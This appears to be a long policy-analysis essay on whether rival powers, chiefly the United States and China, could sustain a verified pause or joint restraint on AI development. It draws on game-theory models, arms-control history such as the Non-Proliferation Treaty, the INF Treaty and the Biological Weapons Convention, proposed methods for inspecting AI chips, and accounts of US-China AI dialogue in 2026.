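Both countries must also be willing to pay for the monitoring. Each gains 1.5 by cooperating (2.5 instead of 1.0), which is the most it will spend. In Gan's example, enough monitoring costs each country 0.86 at the start, so both accept. But a shorter window needs more intense monitoring to give the same 32% chance, so halving the window doubles the cost.

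The time a secret programme would need to catch up gets shorter during the pause, even if both countries comply. At first the follower is six months behind, but it would need 12 months to catch up with a leader that stood still. About four-fifths of its initial progress comes from picking up the leader's methods, and there is less to pick up as the gap closes. The pause freezes the gap in capability, but each country's computing power keeps doubling every six months, so a secret programme that starts later has more computing power to use.

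| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Cost of enough monitoring | What is left of the 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.01 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | 0.70 |

A country will refuse the agreement once its payoff from cooperating falls below the 1.0 it would get from a race. An equilibrium in which both countries accept the agreement and comply therefore exists only until month 18.9, when the window has shrunk to 6.9 months. Mutual racing is an equilibrium throughout. By comparison, the pause in Plan A, a proposal by the AI Futures Project, would last five years.

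How long cooperation can last depends heavily on the cost of monitoring. If that cost were halved, cooperation could be sustained until month 31.8, after which the 36-month pause in Gan's example would end before a cheat could catch up. If it were doubled, no agreement could start. The limit would fall to month 10.9 if a country needed two months to restart its programme, or if computing power doubled every three months instead of every six. Committing both countries to the same verified safety research would extend the limit to month 25.5, because a safer pause is worth more to them. In this model the window would not shrink at all if the follower's research capacity stopped growing, which is an argument for limiting new chips as well as training.

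Monitoring that deters a rational rival may do little to stop one that tries to cheat anyway. A breakout at the start of the pause would still succeed 68% of the time. The monitoring deters a government with exactly these payoffs, but one that valued victory more, or misjudged the odds, might still try and would have a good chance of succeeding. Even if both countries spent their entire gain from cooperation on monitoring, a breakout would succeed about half the time. To cut its chance of success to 10%, each country would have to spend about 5.2, more than three times its gain from cooperation.

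Near-equal rivals have less time. A follower that is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months. Deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example, which is more than either country would pay for, though halving the cost would let an agreement start. If the two countries are exactly level, a secret advance puts the cheat ahead at once. Cooperation can then be sustained until month 12.4 if the cheat needs a lead equal to 12 months of full-speed progress, but not at all if six months' progress is enough.

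All these dates are illustrative. Gan says no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control, and the cost of monitoring is also assumed. A "successful" breakout here means only that the follower passes the paused leader. In Gan's simulation, a leader that did not respond and restarted on schedule would still be first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The follower gains from a breakout only if a temporary lead is useful in itself. The model also has no false alarms and doesn't include repeated renewals of the agreement, which could make cheating less attractive.

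Greater danger makes restraint more valuable, but it can also make the punishment for cheating too dangerous to carry out. The scenario from which Gan took the speed of AI progress is much more dangerous than the payoffs in the table imply, with an 80% chance of catastrophe in a race and 2.3% under a 36-month pause. With those figures, a country that discovered a breakout would rather wait than restart, because restarting would probably end in disaster. Its threat to restart isn't credible until about six months of safety research have made a race more survivable, and cooperation can be sustained only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

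Gan also assumes that a government acts on what it finds. An occasional paper from the National Institute for Public Policy (2026), which is sceptical of arms control, argues that Washington is usually reluctant to confront violators because it wants to protect the negotiating process. With Gan's payoffs, if a cheat expected the other country to act on only half of the violations it found, the chance of detection would have to rise from 32% to 64% to deter cheating. That would lower each country's payoff by about 2.3 at the start of the pause, which is more than either would accept.

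### Inspection can expose a state to attack

Gan treats monitoring as something that countries buy. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, consider the budget for inspectors negligible beside the cost of an arms race. They point instead to the risk that someone who inspects a military base to confirm that it holds no banned weapons will also learn how best to attack it.

In one model, a state might arm and another might inspect it. Inspection has to reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting state would do better to attack or build up its own forces than to keep the agreement. Sometimes no level of inspection meets both requirements, and then the states make no deal, even though a deal would save them both money and reduce their risk.

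Coe and Vaynman find that if inspection revealed only whether a state was complying, the two states could always make a deal, however tempting it was to cheat. With perfect monitoring, the inspecting state would learn of a violation at once and could respond as well as if it had never signed. In a joint pause in research, a country might not be able to respond as well, because it may need time to restart its own programme.

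Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War is their clearest case of the trade-off. Iraq had suspended its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programmes by 1996, although it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed inspectors, almost always at Saddam Hussein's palaces or at sites of the Special Security Office. The office was responsible for hiding weapons programmes, so inspectors needed access to it, but it also protected Saddam. The United States was meanwhile helping his opponents try to overthrow him. The CIA had penetrated the inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters.

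American officials took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq had something to hide, and the United States invaded in 2003. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether inspections would endanger the regime, which is good evidence that the fear was real. Coe and Vaynman also argue that there would have been no war without the trade-off. That is harder to establish, because a government already trying to remove Saddam might not have settled for proof that he had disarmed.

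The United States and the Soviet Union avoided the trade-off between verification and secrecy in the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which eliminated a whole class of land-based missiles. Satellites could miss the missiles' mobile launchers, so both sides needed inspections. American negotiators first proposed inspections anywhere and at any time. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials then realised that they could not accept their own proposal because it would have let Soviet inspectors into plants working on radar and stealth technology. Officials nicknamed the proposal "Fruit Loops" because it would have opened even a breakfast cereal factory to inspection.

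An appendix to Coe and Vaynman's *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* describes the hardest verification problem, a Soviet factory that made both a banned missile, the SS-20, and a permitted one, the SS-25. The two had identical first stages and looked much alike from outside. American engineers designed a sensor for the factory gate that measured the second stage through the missile's canister. Inspectors could use it to identify which missile was leaving without learning how the permitted one worked. Both governments understood that the Soviet Union could still hide some violations, but they judged the risk of detection high enough to deter cheating.

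Technology was only part of the explanation. Soviet political leaders also came to believe that their generals opposed inspections mainly to hide waste and disorganisation, whose exposure would embarrass the army without helping the United States defeat it. Jane Vaynman has since argued more generally in *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), according to the book's New Books Network page, that uncertainty from political changes, such as a new leader, can make arms control possible. This complicates the earlier theory, because if a change of leaders can turn a severe trade-off into a mild one, it is difficult to tell how severe the trade-off is until the negotiations are over.

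States can abandon an agreement even if it has good inspections. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* lists the INF Treaty among several that the parties have abandoned. In 2023, Russia suspended its participation in the transparency process of New START, another nuclear treaty.

States can avoid the trade-off if they limit something they can see from outside. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships without any inspections, because a battleship took years to build and was hard to hide from spies. They reached no agreement to limit aircraft or armies, which would have required inspectors. Britain resisted inspection partly because it would have revealed how small its stocks of war material were. In the 1972 SALT I agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile silos and submarines rather than the missiles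 themselves, because their satellites could count silos and submarines.

### A ban that nobody could check

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but did not provide for inspections. A state that suspected a violation could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet Union joined the convention and secretly expanded its programme. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and Soviet authorities blamed contaminated meat. Western governments began to learn the programme's true size only after a senior scientist defected in 1989.

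The convention met almost none of the conditions for a self-enforcing agreement. Cheating was unlikely to be detected, and the Soviet Union could block the only formal response. The United States had also renounced biological weapons in 1969, before the treaty existed, so its restraint did not depend on Soviet compliance. A state has little to lose by cheating if it expects its rival to hold back regardless.

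Inspections might not have prevented the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, explain that biological weapons are hard to distinguish from peaceful work, partly because some of the agents used in both are microscopic. Even after the scale of the Soviet programme was known, the United States turned down routine inspections that would have given it a better chance of catching further violations. It did so mainly to protect its own research on defence against biological weapons, according to Leitenberg and Zilinskas, whose history of the programme Coe and Vaynman quote.

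Vaynman and Volpe compared 24 military technologies and found that arms control is hardest when a technology's military uses look like its civilian ones and it is widespread in the economy and the armed forces. Outsiders then need intrusive inspections to tell the uses apart, and because the technology is so widespread, those inspections reveal a lot about other things. States failed to make agreements on almost every technology of this kind, including drones and cyber weapons. Military and peaceful uses of nuclear technology are also hard to tell apart, but the technology is confined to relatively few places, and states have accepted intensive inspections of it, including under the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

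### What inspectors of AI could check

AI looks difficult in both respects. The same model can write business software or find weaknesses in an enemy's networks, and companies and armies use AI for many purposes. But developing the most capable systems takes large numbers of specialised chips, which inspectors can count. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, November 2024) surveys what an inspection system could do with these chips, assuming it had to catch a determined and well-funded government.

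Inspectors would first need to know where the chips are. Governments could declare their data centres, and inspectors could visit them, count the chips and install cameras to check that none leave. Scher and Thiergart think this could begin immediately if governments allowed access. Inspectors would also have to track the supply of new chips, which is easier because few companies make them. They could instead work out roughly where a chip is without visiting, by measuring how quickly it responds to servers in different parts of the world. But the chip would use a secret key to identify itself, and anyone who extracted the key could fake its location.

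Inspectors would then have to check what the chips are doing. A data centre could keep a register of the work done on its chips, and inspectors could repeat a sample of that work to see whether the register was accurate. If the register accounted for nearly all the available chip time, too little would be left for a secret training run. Repeating the work without exposing trade or military secrets would require a data centre that both sides trusted, which Scher and Thiergart call a tall order. Measuring how much power the chips use would be less intrusive, but a government could probably disguise a training run.

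One of the more promising methods is to limit how much data can pass between groups of chips. Training one model across many groups requires them to exchange far more data than answering users' questions does, so a strict limit could prevent such training while still letting the chips answer questions. Inspectors would need physical access to set up the limit but would not need to see any code. Another idea is to attach a sealed processor to each chip that checks the chip's work and destroys the chip if someone tampers with it. Scher and Thiergart estimated that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and fit it to existing chips.

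Inspectors could also test the AI models. Secure hardware could let a country run agreed tests on a rival's model without copying it, although existing chips might not withstand an attack by a government. The science of such tests was at an early stage, which is a bigger problem because a dangerous model might pass. Interviews with staff and protection for whistleblowers need no new technology, and might have exposed the Soviet biological weapons programme sooner if Soviet scientists had been free to talk.

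Two trends make secret cheating harder to prevent. Developers are learning to spread training across many sites, so inspectors might have to watch data centres with only a few thousand chips. They are also finding more efficient methods, so a given number of chips can produce a more capable model each year. An agreement that limited computing power would need to lower its limits over time to keep capability capped at the same level.

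Scher and Thiergart judged that most of these methods needed years of development. They point out that access can often make up for missing technology, as when inspectors count chips in person. But the inspections that are ready first would also reveal the most to a rival about a country's data centres, and Coe and Vaynman's cases suggest governments will resist them for that reason. Less revealing methods take time to build. In late 1983, the Pentagon asked Sandia National Laboratories for ways to monitor a missile factory's gate, four years before the INF Treaty.

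## When have rival great powers acted together against a danger they share?

The United States and the Soviet Union tried to bring nuclear weapons under joint control in 1946 and failed. Twenty years later, while still rivals, they worked together to keep other states from building them, with much more success. The main difference was that the later effort mostly required other states to hold back, while joint control would have restricted the two powers themselves.

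### From the Baruch Plan to the Non-Proliferation Treaty

In June 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs. Its delegate Bernard Baruch proposed to the United Nations that an international authority own or control all potentially dangerous atomic activity, from uranium mining onwards. Inspectors would look for secret work, and no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to protect a violator. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock once this system was working.

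Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, in which states would ban atomic bombs and destroy existing ones before working out the controls. In December the UN's Atomic Energy Commission approved Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan needed Soviet agreement, which never came, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

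Each government proposed the order of steps that was safer for itself. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory to inspectors and given up its bomb programme while the United States still had bombs. If the plan had collapsed after that, only the Americans would have known how to make bombs. Under Gromyko's plan, the United States would have destroyed its bombs without being able to check whether the Soviet Union was building any. Historians still disagree about whether either government expected the other to accept its plan.

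The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 required much less of the two powers. It recognises only five nuclear-weapon states, those that had tested a bomb before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. Those five may not give nuclear weapons to anyone else or help others to make them. All other members promise not to acquire any and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In return they get access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise from the nuclear powers to negotiate about disarmament.

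The hardest issue in negotiating the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty was West Germany's possible access to nuclear weapons. In the early 1960s the United States was promoting a fleet of nuclear-armed ships, each crewed by sailors from several NATO countries, possibly including West Germany. The Soviet Union would not sign a treaty that allowed such a fleet. The United States let the plan lapse, and the two governments agreed on a first article that bans handing over nuclear weapons or control of them. They presented identical drafts to a disarmament conference in Geneva in August 1967, and the treaty opened for signature in July 1968.

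Neither superpower had to disarm first or let inspectors into its bases. If one had broken the treaty by arming an ally, the other would still have had its whole arsenal. The fear of being exploited, which had been enough to defeat the Baruch Plan, was therefore much weaker.

### Why the superpowers had to collude

Scholars have usually explained the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as either a cartel or a grand bargain. In the cartel account, the nuclear powers imposed unequal rules on everyone else to protect their own position. In the grand bargain account, the other states willingly gave up the bomb in exchange for peaceful nuclear technology and eventual disarmament. Coe and Vaynman combined the two in a 2015 article, *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*. In their model, most states comply willingly because they would rather have no bomb than live in a world where many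 states have one. A few want the bomb anyway, and the superpowers have to coerce them.

An invented example shows why the superpowers need both each other and the willing majority. Suppose that each superpower values a world with no new nuclear states at 10, and that stopping one state determined to get nuclear weapons imposes a burden of 2 in aid, threats and damaged relations. If six states are determined, a superpower acting alone would bear 12, more than the result is worth. If the two share the work, each bears 6 and comes out ahead. But if twelve states are determined, each superpower bears 12 even when they share, and they will give up.

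Besides cost, superpowers have reason to work together because a state under pressure from one can turn to the other for help. If one superpower restrained its allies while the other armed its own clients, the first would lose influence without becoming safer. Each therefore needs to know that the other is restraining its own side too.

States' willingness to go without nuclear weapons also depends on whether other states are coerced into doing so. In 1963 the Swedish prime minister, Tage Erlander, told the United States that Sweden could build nuclear weapons quickly but did not want to, and that its decision would depend on whether West Germany got them. Stopping a few determined states therefore helps keep others willing to go without. If the superpowers stopped enforcing the rules, the number of states they had to coerce could grow beyond what they could manage.

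Coe and Vaynman think the superpowers could have agreed on a nonproliferation treaty in the 1950s but still saw advantages in letting some of their clients have the bomb. France and China became harder to manage once they had nuclear weapons, which convinced the superpowers that a nuclear-armed ally was a danger to its own patron.

Maddux (2017), in *Article Review Forum 68*, introduced four scholars' responses to this and related work. The scholars found good evidence that the two governments colluded. The governments reached their understanding in private and sometimes disguised it. They pressed other states to accept the treaty, refused to help states that wanted the bomb, and responded together to suspicious activity, such as South Africa's in 1977.

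The historian Leopoldo Nuti accepts that the superpowers colluded but doubts that troublesome allies were the reason. He argues that the Soviet Union was more worried about West Germany than about China. He also points out that by the 1960s the Soviet Union could strike the United States directly, which made it much riskier for Washington to share control of nuclear weapons with allies. Both governments wanted to stabilise Europe, and he sees the treaty as partly a result of that.

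Nuti concludes that both superpowers put non-proliferation aside when they had more urgent goals, and Soviet policy towards India supports this. In the late 1960s a Soviet diplomat at the UN said that the Non-Proliferation Treaty was "directed against the FRG", meaning West Germany, and that an Indian or Pakistani bomb would cause no serious international tension. When India tested a nuclear device in 1974, the Soviet Union did not criticise it, partly because a nuclear India might be useful against China. The United States made similar exceptions for its own friends.

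Another reviewer, Elisabeth Roehrlich, asked how the superpowers' cooperation before China had the bomb fits the theory. The superpowers had helped create the IAEA in 1957 and agreed to a partial ban on nuclear tests in 1963.

The evidence of collusion cannot show which motive mattered most, because two powers would behave in much the same way whether they feared their allies, feared a war over Germany or simply wanted to keep a near-monopoly. The motive matters for anyone who hopes to repeat the arrangement with another technology. If Nuti is right, rivals will cooperate only where the technology's spread also threatens something they both care about more than the spread itself.

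### Treaty terms, side deals and exclusion

Coe and Vaynman's model explains why the great powers are able to enforce the rules. Verdier's *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime* (2008) explains which states end up outside those rules. It treats the nuclear powers as a single buyer that offers other states benefits in exchange for giving up the bomb.

In his model each state has one main rival. Let z be the advantage a state gains over its rival if it alone has the bomb, and c the cost of building it. A state that arms alone gets z − c, and its rival gets −z. If both arm, each gets −c, and if neither does, each gets 0. When z is greater than c, this is a prisoner's dilemma. The nuclear powers can offer a state a reward, a, for joining the treaty and threaten it with a punishment, d, for staying out.

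If the rival joins, a state gets a by joining too and z − c − d by staying out. It will join if:

a ≥ z − c − d

The condition is the same if the rival stays out, because the state then gets a − z by joining and −c − d by staying out. A state is therefore harder to win over if its rival is more dangerous or if it is rich enough to afford the bomb easily.

A state might also join, take the reward and cheat. If q is the chance that inspectors miss the cheating, and the reward is just large enough to make the state join, the penalty for cheating, s, has to be at least:

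s = q(z − c)/(1 − q) + d

A state with a z of 10, a c of 2 and a d of 1 needs a reward of 7. If inspectors miss half of all cheating, the penalty for cheating has to be 9, but if they miss only a fifth, a penalty of 3 is enough. A harsher punishment for staying out brings in reluctant states that are more tempted to cheat once they join, so it also calls for a harsher penalty for cheating.

The nuclear powers can offer every state the same terms in one treaty or negotiate a separate deal with each. A treaty takes less negotiating, but its terms must be generous enough to persuade the most reluctant member, and every other member gets them too. Separate deals let the powers offer each state only what it needs to agree.

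Suppose, to simplify Verdier's model, that ten states need rewards of 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10. Negotiating any deal costs 3.5, and the nuclear powers value each state's renunciation at 13. Their best plan is as follows:

| States | Reward each one needs | Best offer | Cost of each state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 1 to 4 | The treaty, with a reward of 4 for all | 4, plus 3.5 in total for negotiating |
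| 5 to 9 | 5 to 9 | The treaty and a side deal | 8.5 to 12.5 |
| 10 | 10 | None | 13.5 if it were included |

Raising the treaty's reward to bring in state 5 would mean paying each of the first four states 1 more, which would cost more than negotiating with state 5 separately. Paying state 10 to renounce would cost more than its renunciation is worth, so the nuclear powers leave it out and punish it, partly to show the other states that they would be punished for staying out.

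A holdout is therefore a predicted result of the regime's design. State 10 may be as rational as the others and may understand the offer, but it has a more dangerous rival or more to gain from the bomb, and nobody is willing to offer enough to persuade it to forgo the bomb. The result also depends on how much punishing state 10 would hurt the nuclear powers themselves. If it reduced their payoff by 1, they would do slightly better to meet state 10's terms.

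States tended to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty when they had no serious nuclear rival or when a superpower protected them. Mexico, Peru, Senegal and Morocco had no such rival and ratified it quickly. Members of NATO and the Soviet bloc already had a superpower's protection. South Korea needed a side deal. It planned to buy a French plant that could extract plutonium for bombs, but dropped the purchase after the United States threatened to stop supplying a reactor under construction and promised to keep its troops in the country. India, Pakistan and Israel, which all had dangerous enemies nearby, never joined.

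Verdier also tested the idea on ratifications by up to 157 countries. At any given time, a country in a long-running military rivalry was 41% less likely to ratify than a similar country without one. A superpower's promise of defence made ratification 71% more likely. Richer and more populous countries, which could more easily afford a bomb, were slower to join.

The results on rivalry and wealth support the model well. The result on defence promises is weaker evidence that the superpowers used rewards to get signatures, since NATO was almost twenty years older than the treaty. It also appears only after Verdier accounts for the Rio Pact, an American-led defence treaty whose Latin American members were less likely to ratify than other countries. He has no ready explanation for this exception.

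### The suppliers' group

The main punishment for staying outside the treaty was losing access to nuclear fuel and technology, which worked only if all the sellers took part. After India's 1974 test, seven of them formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, West Germany, Japan and Canada. They drew up a list of materials and equipment whose export they would control.

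The group soon stopped working. The United States, Canada and Australia controlled most of the uranium, while companies in France, West Germany, Switzerland and Belgium wanted to sell plants for enriching it or extracting plutonium. Members did not meet for thirteen years, and the list went out of date. The United States also relaxed its own rules. President Carter exempted India from sanctions, and President Reagan kept up military aid to Pakistan because of the war in Afghanistan.

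Verdier finds that countries ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty at about half the usual rate between 1977 and 1991. In those years Brazil and Argentina, both outside the treaty, began weapons programmes, and South Africa built a bomb. Four members, Iraq, Iran, Libya and North Korea, began to cheat. For nearly a decade, Iraq hid from inspectors a programme that employed 7,000 people. After the 1991 Gulf War exposed it, France and Germany agreed to tighter export controls, the nuclear suppliers added thousands of items to their control list, and the IAEA got stronger powers of inspection. Many of the remaining states then joined the treaty.

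That sequence suggests that joint denial works when the sellers cooperate, but the Cold War ended at almost the same time as the group revived. Verdier treats the two events as a single change in his statistics, so we cannot tell from his results which one brought in the new members. South Africa and the former Soviet republics, for example, had other reasons to reconsider.

### How far the cooperation has decayed

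Coe and Vaynman's model has two superpowers. In 2017 Julia Macdonald, a reviewer in the forum, asked what would happen if the United States became unwilling to enforce the rules, and whether China would help enforce them as the Soviet Union had.

The Quincy Institute's January 2026 brief, *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation*, gives a discouraging answer. In the 1990s and 2000s, Russia and China often resisted harsh measures but supported UN sanctions on North Korea. They also helped negotiate the 2015 agreement that limited Iran's nuclear programme. Their support mattered because a state that lost American trade could otherwise have turned to them.

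Since 2018 China has called for relief from the sanctions on North Korea and obstructed new ones. Russia began to depend on North Korean and Iranian weapons after it invaded Ukraine in 2022, and now shields both countries. It has since ended the UN's independent monitoring of sanctions on North Korea, and China and Russia both dispute the UN sanctions on Iran. Russia also blocked agreement at the 2022 conference to review the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

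The United States contributed to the breakdown. It left the Iran agreement in 2018 and the INF Treaty in 2019, and it bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. Restraint between the great powers has also weakened. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, was due to expire in February 2026. China used to stay out of nuclear arms control talks because its arsenal was small. It is now building up quickly but still refuses to join.

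The Quincy brief argues that the United States, Russia and China still have an interest in cooperating. If Russia and China let their partners acquire nuclear weapons, nearby American allies such as Japan and South Korea may want them too. This resembles the earlier worry about West Germany. The brief also notes that the great powers made many of their agreements when relations were bad. But it was written to persuade Washington to negotiate, and it shows only that all three would gain from cooperating. In a stag hunt, rivals can fail to cooperate even when they know this.

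The common aim has not quite disappeared. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington in September 2026, the White House said they had agreed that Iran can never have a nuclear weapon (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026). They also made an agreement about AI at the summit.

### What the United States and China have agreed on AI

In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi met in Lima and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This statement of restraint was easy to make and hardly needed enforcing, because each government has its own reasons for not letting a machine start a nuclear war, whatever the other does. Nobody has a way to check whether either government is abiding by it.

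At the Beijing summit in May 2026, the two governments discussed how to keep powerful AI models away from non-state actors. This aim was closer to the logic of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, because both could keep their own models and deny them to others. A Fudan University commentary (2026) called the long-term prospects for cooperation promising. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, American specialists and others were less sure what the new channels for dialogue would achieve.

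Officials held a first dialogue on AI in September, during trade talks before the Washington summit. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, noted that President Trump was rejecting such guardrails in public at the time. The summit then produced two commitments, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' versions:

| | White House | Chinese State Council |
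|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

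"Super intelligence" here is the Trump administration's name for all AI, not only AI that far exceeds human abilities. The White House announced that both sides had agreed to use the term, but it does not appear in the Chinese version. Otherwise the two texts match closely, and neither contains a promise to limit anything.

Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. Chinese commentators had the same concern. 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a post from a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, proposed that the November talks settle what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control, which incidents a government must report, how quickly, and what happens if it does not. It argued that without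 reports there would be no record of cases from which to learn how the risks develop.

A shared record of AI incidents would be useful for later restraint because it might reduce uncertainty about where the danger begins. In Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments, groups that did not know this failed to cooperate. Warning the other government about an AI accident could also keep it from mistaking the accident for a deliberate attack.

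On 10 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, set out plans for the next meeting, in Shenzhen. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that the two countries would share methods of testing models and alert each other directly about serious incidents. The dialogue involved no commitment to slow AI development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). Six days later the United States announced tighter limits on China's access to advanced AI chips.

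Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), Trump told NBC afterwards that they thought it was good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition". The same day, he promised to block strong regulation of AI. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump* (2026), does not mention guardrails. It reports that Xi called for more "communication and coordination" against AI's safety risks, and for AI to always remain under human control.

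The leaders therefore discussed AI in November, but there is no public sign that the promised session of the dialogue took place. Xinhua's account of the summit does not mention one. On 24 November, a caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article about what the two governments should discuss next, still described the next dialogue as set for November. A week earlier, EconoTimes had found no public statement of who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert (*U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

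So far the United States and China have talked, but apart from the 2024 statement, neither has agreed to hold back from anything. Nobody has defined the "minimum guardrails", so there is no way to tell whether either government is keeping to them. The two governments have also not begun to deny the technology jointly to others. The nuclear suppliers, including both the United States and the Soviet Union, agreed on a list of what they would not sell. The United States is instead denying AI chips to China, whose help it would need to keep powerful models from anyone else.

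Joint denial might still be an easier next step than mutual restraint, as it was in the 1960s, because both powers could keep what they have. However, China would have to hold back some of the open-source AI models it now gives away, because anyone can download and run them, including non-state groups. Roytburg describes Beijing as courting the rest of the world with these models. France and Germany had to make a similar concession, accepting limits on their nuclear exports, before the suppliers' group could work again.

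## Why does one holdout matter, and why is an actor with little to lose hard to deter?

Two great powers that agree to pause may still face the danger if a third state goes ahead. In the stag hunt of the opening section, each power scores 2 when both pause, because that removes a 20% chance of a disaster costing 10 points. If a third state is certain to advance, the 20% chance exists whatever the two powers do, and a mutual pause is worth 0. The other payoffs already included the danger, so they stay the same:

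| What the two powers do | No holdout | A third state is certain to advance |
|---|---|---|
| This power advances, its rival pauses | 1 | 1 |
| Both pause | 2 | 0 |
| Both advance | −1 | −1 |
| This power pauses, its rival advances | −2 | −2 |
| Name of the game | Stag hunt | Prisoner's dilemma |

With the holdout, each power does better by advancing than by pausing, whatever its rival does. If the rival pauses, advancing scores 1 instead of 0, and if the rival advances, advancing scores −1 instead of −2. The powers are back in a prisoner's dilemma, even though neither has changed its mind about the danger.

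Suppose the third state brings on the danger only with probability r. A mutual pause is then worth 2 − 2r, which beats the 1 point for advancing alone only while r is below one half. The powers also need more trust in each other as r rises. If p is the probability that the rival pauses, pausing earns p(2 − 2r) − 2(1 − p) on average and advancing earns p − (1 − p), so a power should pause only if:

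p > 1/(2(1 − r))

Without a holdout, each power has to be more than 50% sure that its rival will hold back. If r is 25%, it has to be 67% sure, and if r is 40%, 83% sure. So restraint between the powers depends on containing the holdout, and even a partly contained holdout can break up an agreement between powers that barely trust each other.

This result assumes that further projects add nothing to the danger created by the first. Suppose instead that each state that advances creates an independent 20% chance of the same disaster. If one power joins the holdout, the combined chance is 36%. That power then scores 3 − 3.6, or −0.6, which is worse than the 0 it would score by pausing with its rival. If its rival has already joined the holdout, pausing is still slightly better than advancing (−3.6 against about −3.9). Both powers should therefore keep pausing even though the holdout does not.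 A government that says a holdout leaves it no choice is assuming that its own project would add little to the danger. It may also fear that the holdout will overtake it, a risk that neither version includes.

### How likely punishment has to be

Let K be what a state gets if it complies with a demand to hold back, W what it gets if it defies the demand and succeeds, and L what it gets if it defies the demand and others punish it. If the chance of punishment is q, defiance is worth (1 − q)W + qL on average. That is less than K, and the threat deters the state, when:

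q > (W − K)/(W − L)

The same fraction set the chance of timely detection needed to deter cheating on a joint pause in AI development. The following numbers are invented:

| State | Complying (K) | Success (W) | Punishment (L) | Chance of punishment needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated into the world economy | 10 | 12 | 2 | more than 20% |
| Isolated | 3 | 6 | 2 | more than 75% |

The integrated state would risk 8 points to gain 2, while the isolated state would risk only 1 point to gain 3. Punishment therefore has to be almost four times as likely to deter the isolated state, even though success is worth half as much to it. Such a state is often isolated because others have already punished it, and each sanction they keep in place regardless of its behavior moves K closer to L.

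The table assumes that a state that complies is left alone. Suppose the integrated state expects punishment half the time even if it complies. Complying is then worth the average of 10 and 2, which is 6, and the chance of punishment for defiance has to exceed 60% instead of 20%. More generally, if a is the chance of punishment despite compliance, the condition becomes:

q > 1 − (1 − a)(K − L)/(W − L)

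If a is 100%, the right-hand side is 1, and no threat can work, however severe. If the punishment is so extreme that L is far below both K and W, the right-hand side is close to a, and the threat works as long as defiance is clearly more likely than compliance to bring the punishment.

### Why an actor may have little to lose

Actors can have little to lose for quite different reasons, and a remedy that suits one may do nothing for another.

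| Why it has little to lose | Effect on its choice | Remedy that fits best |
|---|---|---|
| It is already isolated | K is close to L | Inducement, a benefit for complying |
| Its rulers expect to fall | K is close to L for the rulers, if not for the country | Assurance that they will survive if they comply |
| It doubts that compliance will be rewarded | It expects to get less than K | Assurance that punishment will stop |
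| It rejects the others' view of the danger | W looks higher to it than to them | Persuasion |
| It has no territory to punish | q is low | Denial, which makes success harder or less valuable |

For the isolated state in the earlier example, an inducement worth 1 point would lower the chance of punishment needed to deter it from 75% to 50%. The powers could get the same result by making the punishment 2 points worse, but they may have little left to use except force if they no longer trade with the state.

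An inducement works best if the powers can take it back. Trager and Zagorcheva (2005), in *Deterring Terrorism*, compare two concessions a government might make to an armed group. Releasing captured fighters strengthens the group and gives the government no leverage afterward, whereas a government that stays out of the group's local conflict can still threaten to intervene later. By the same reasoning, yearly fuel deliveries give more leverage than a single payment. Any concession may also encourage others to make similar demands.

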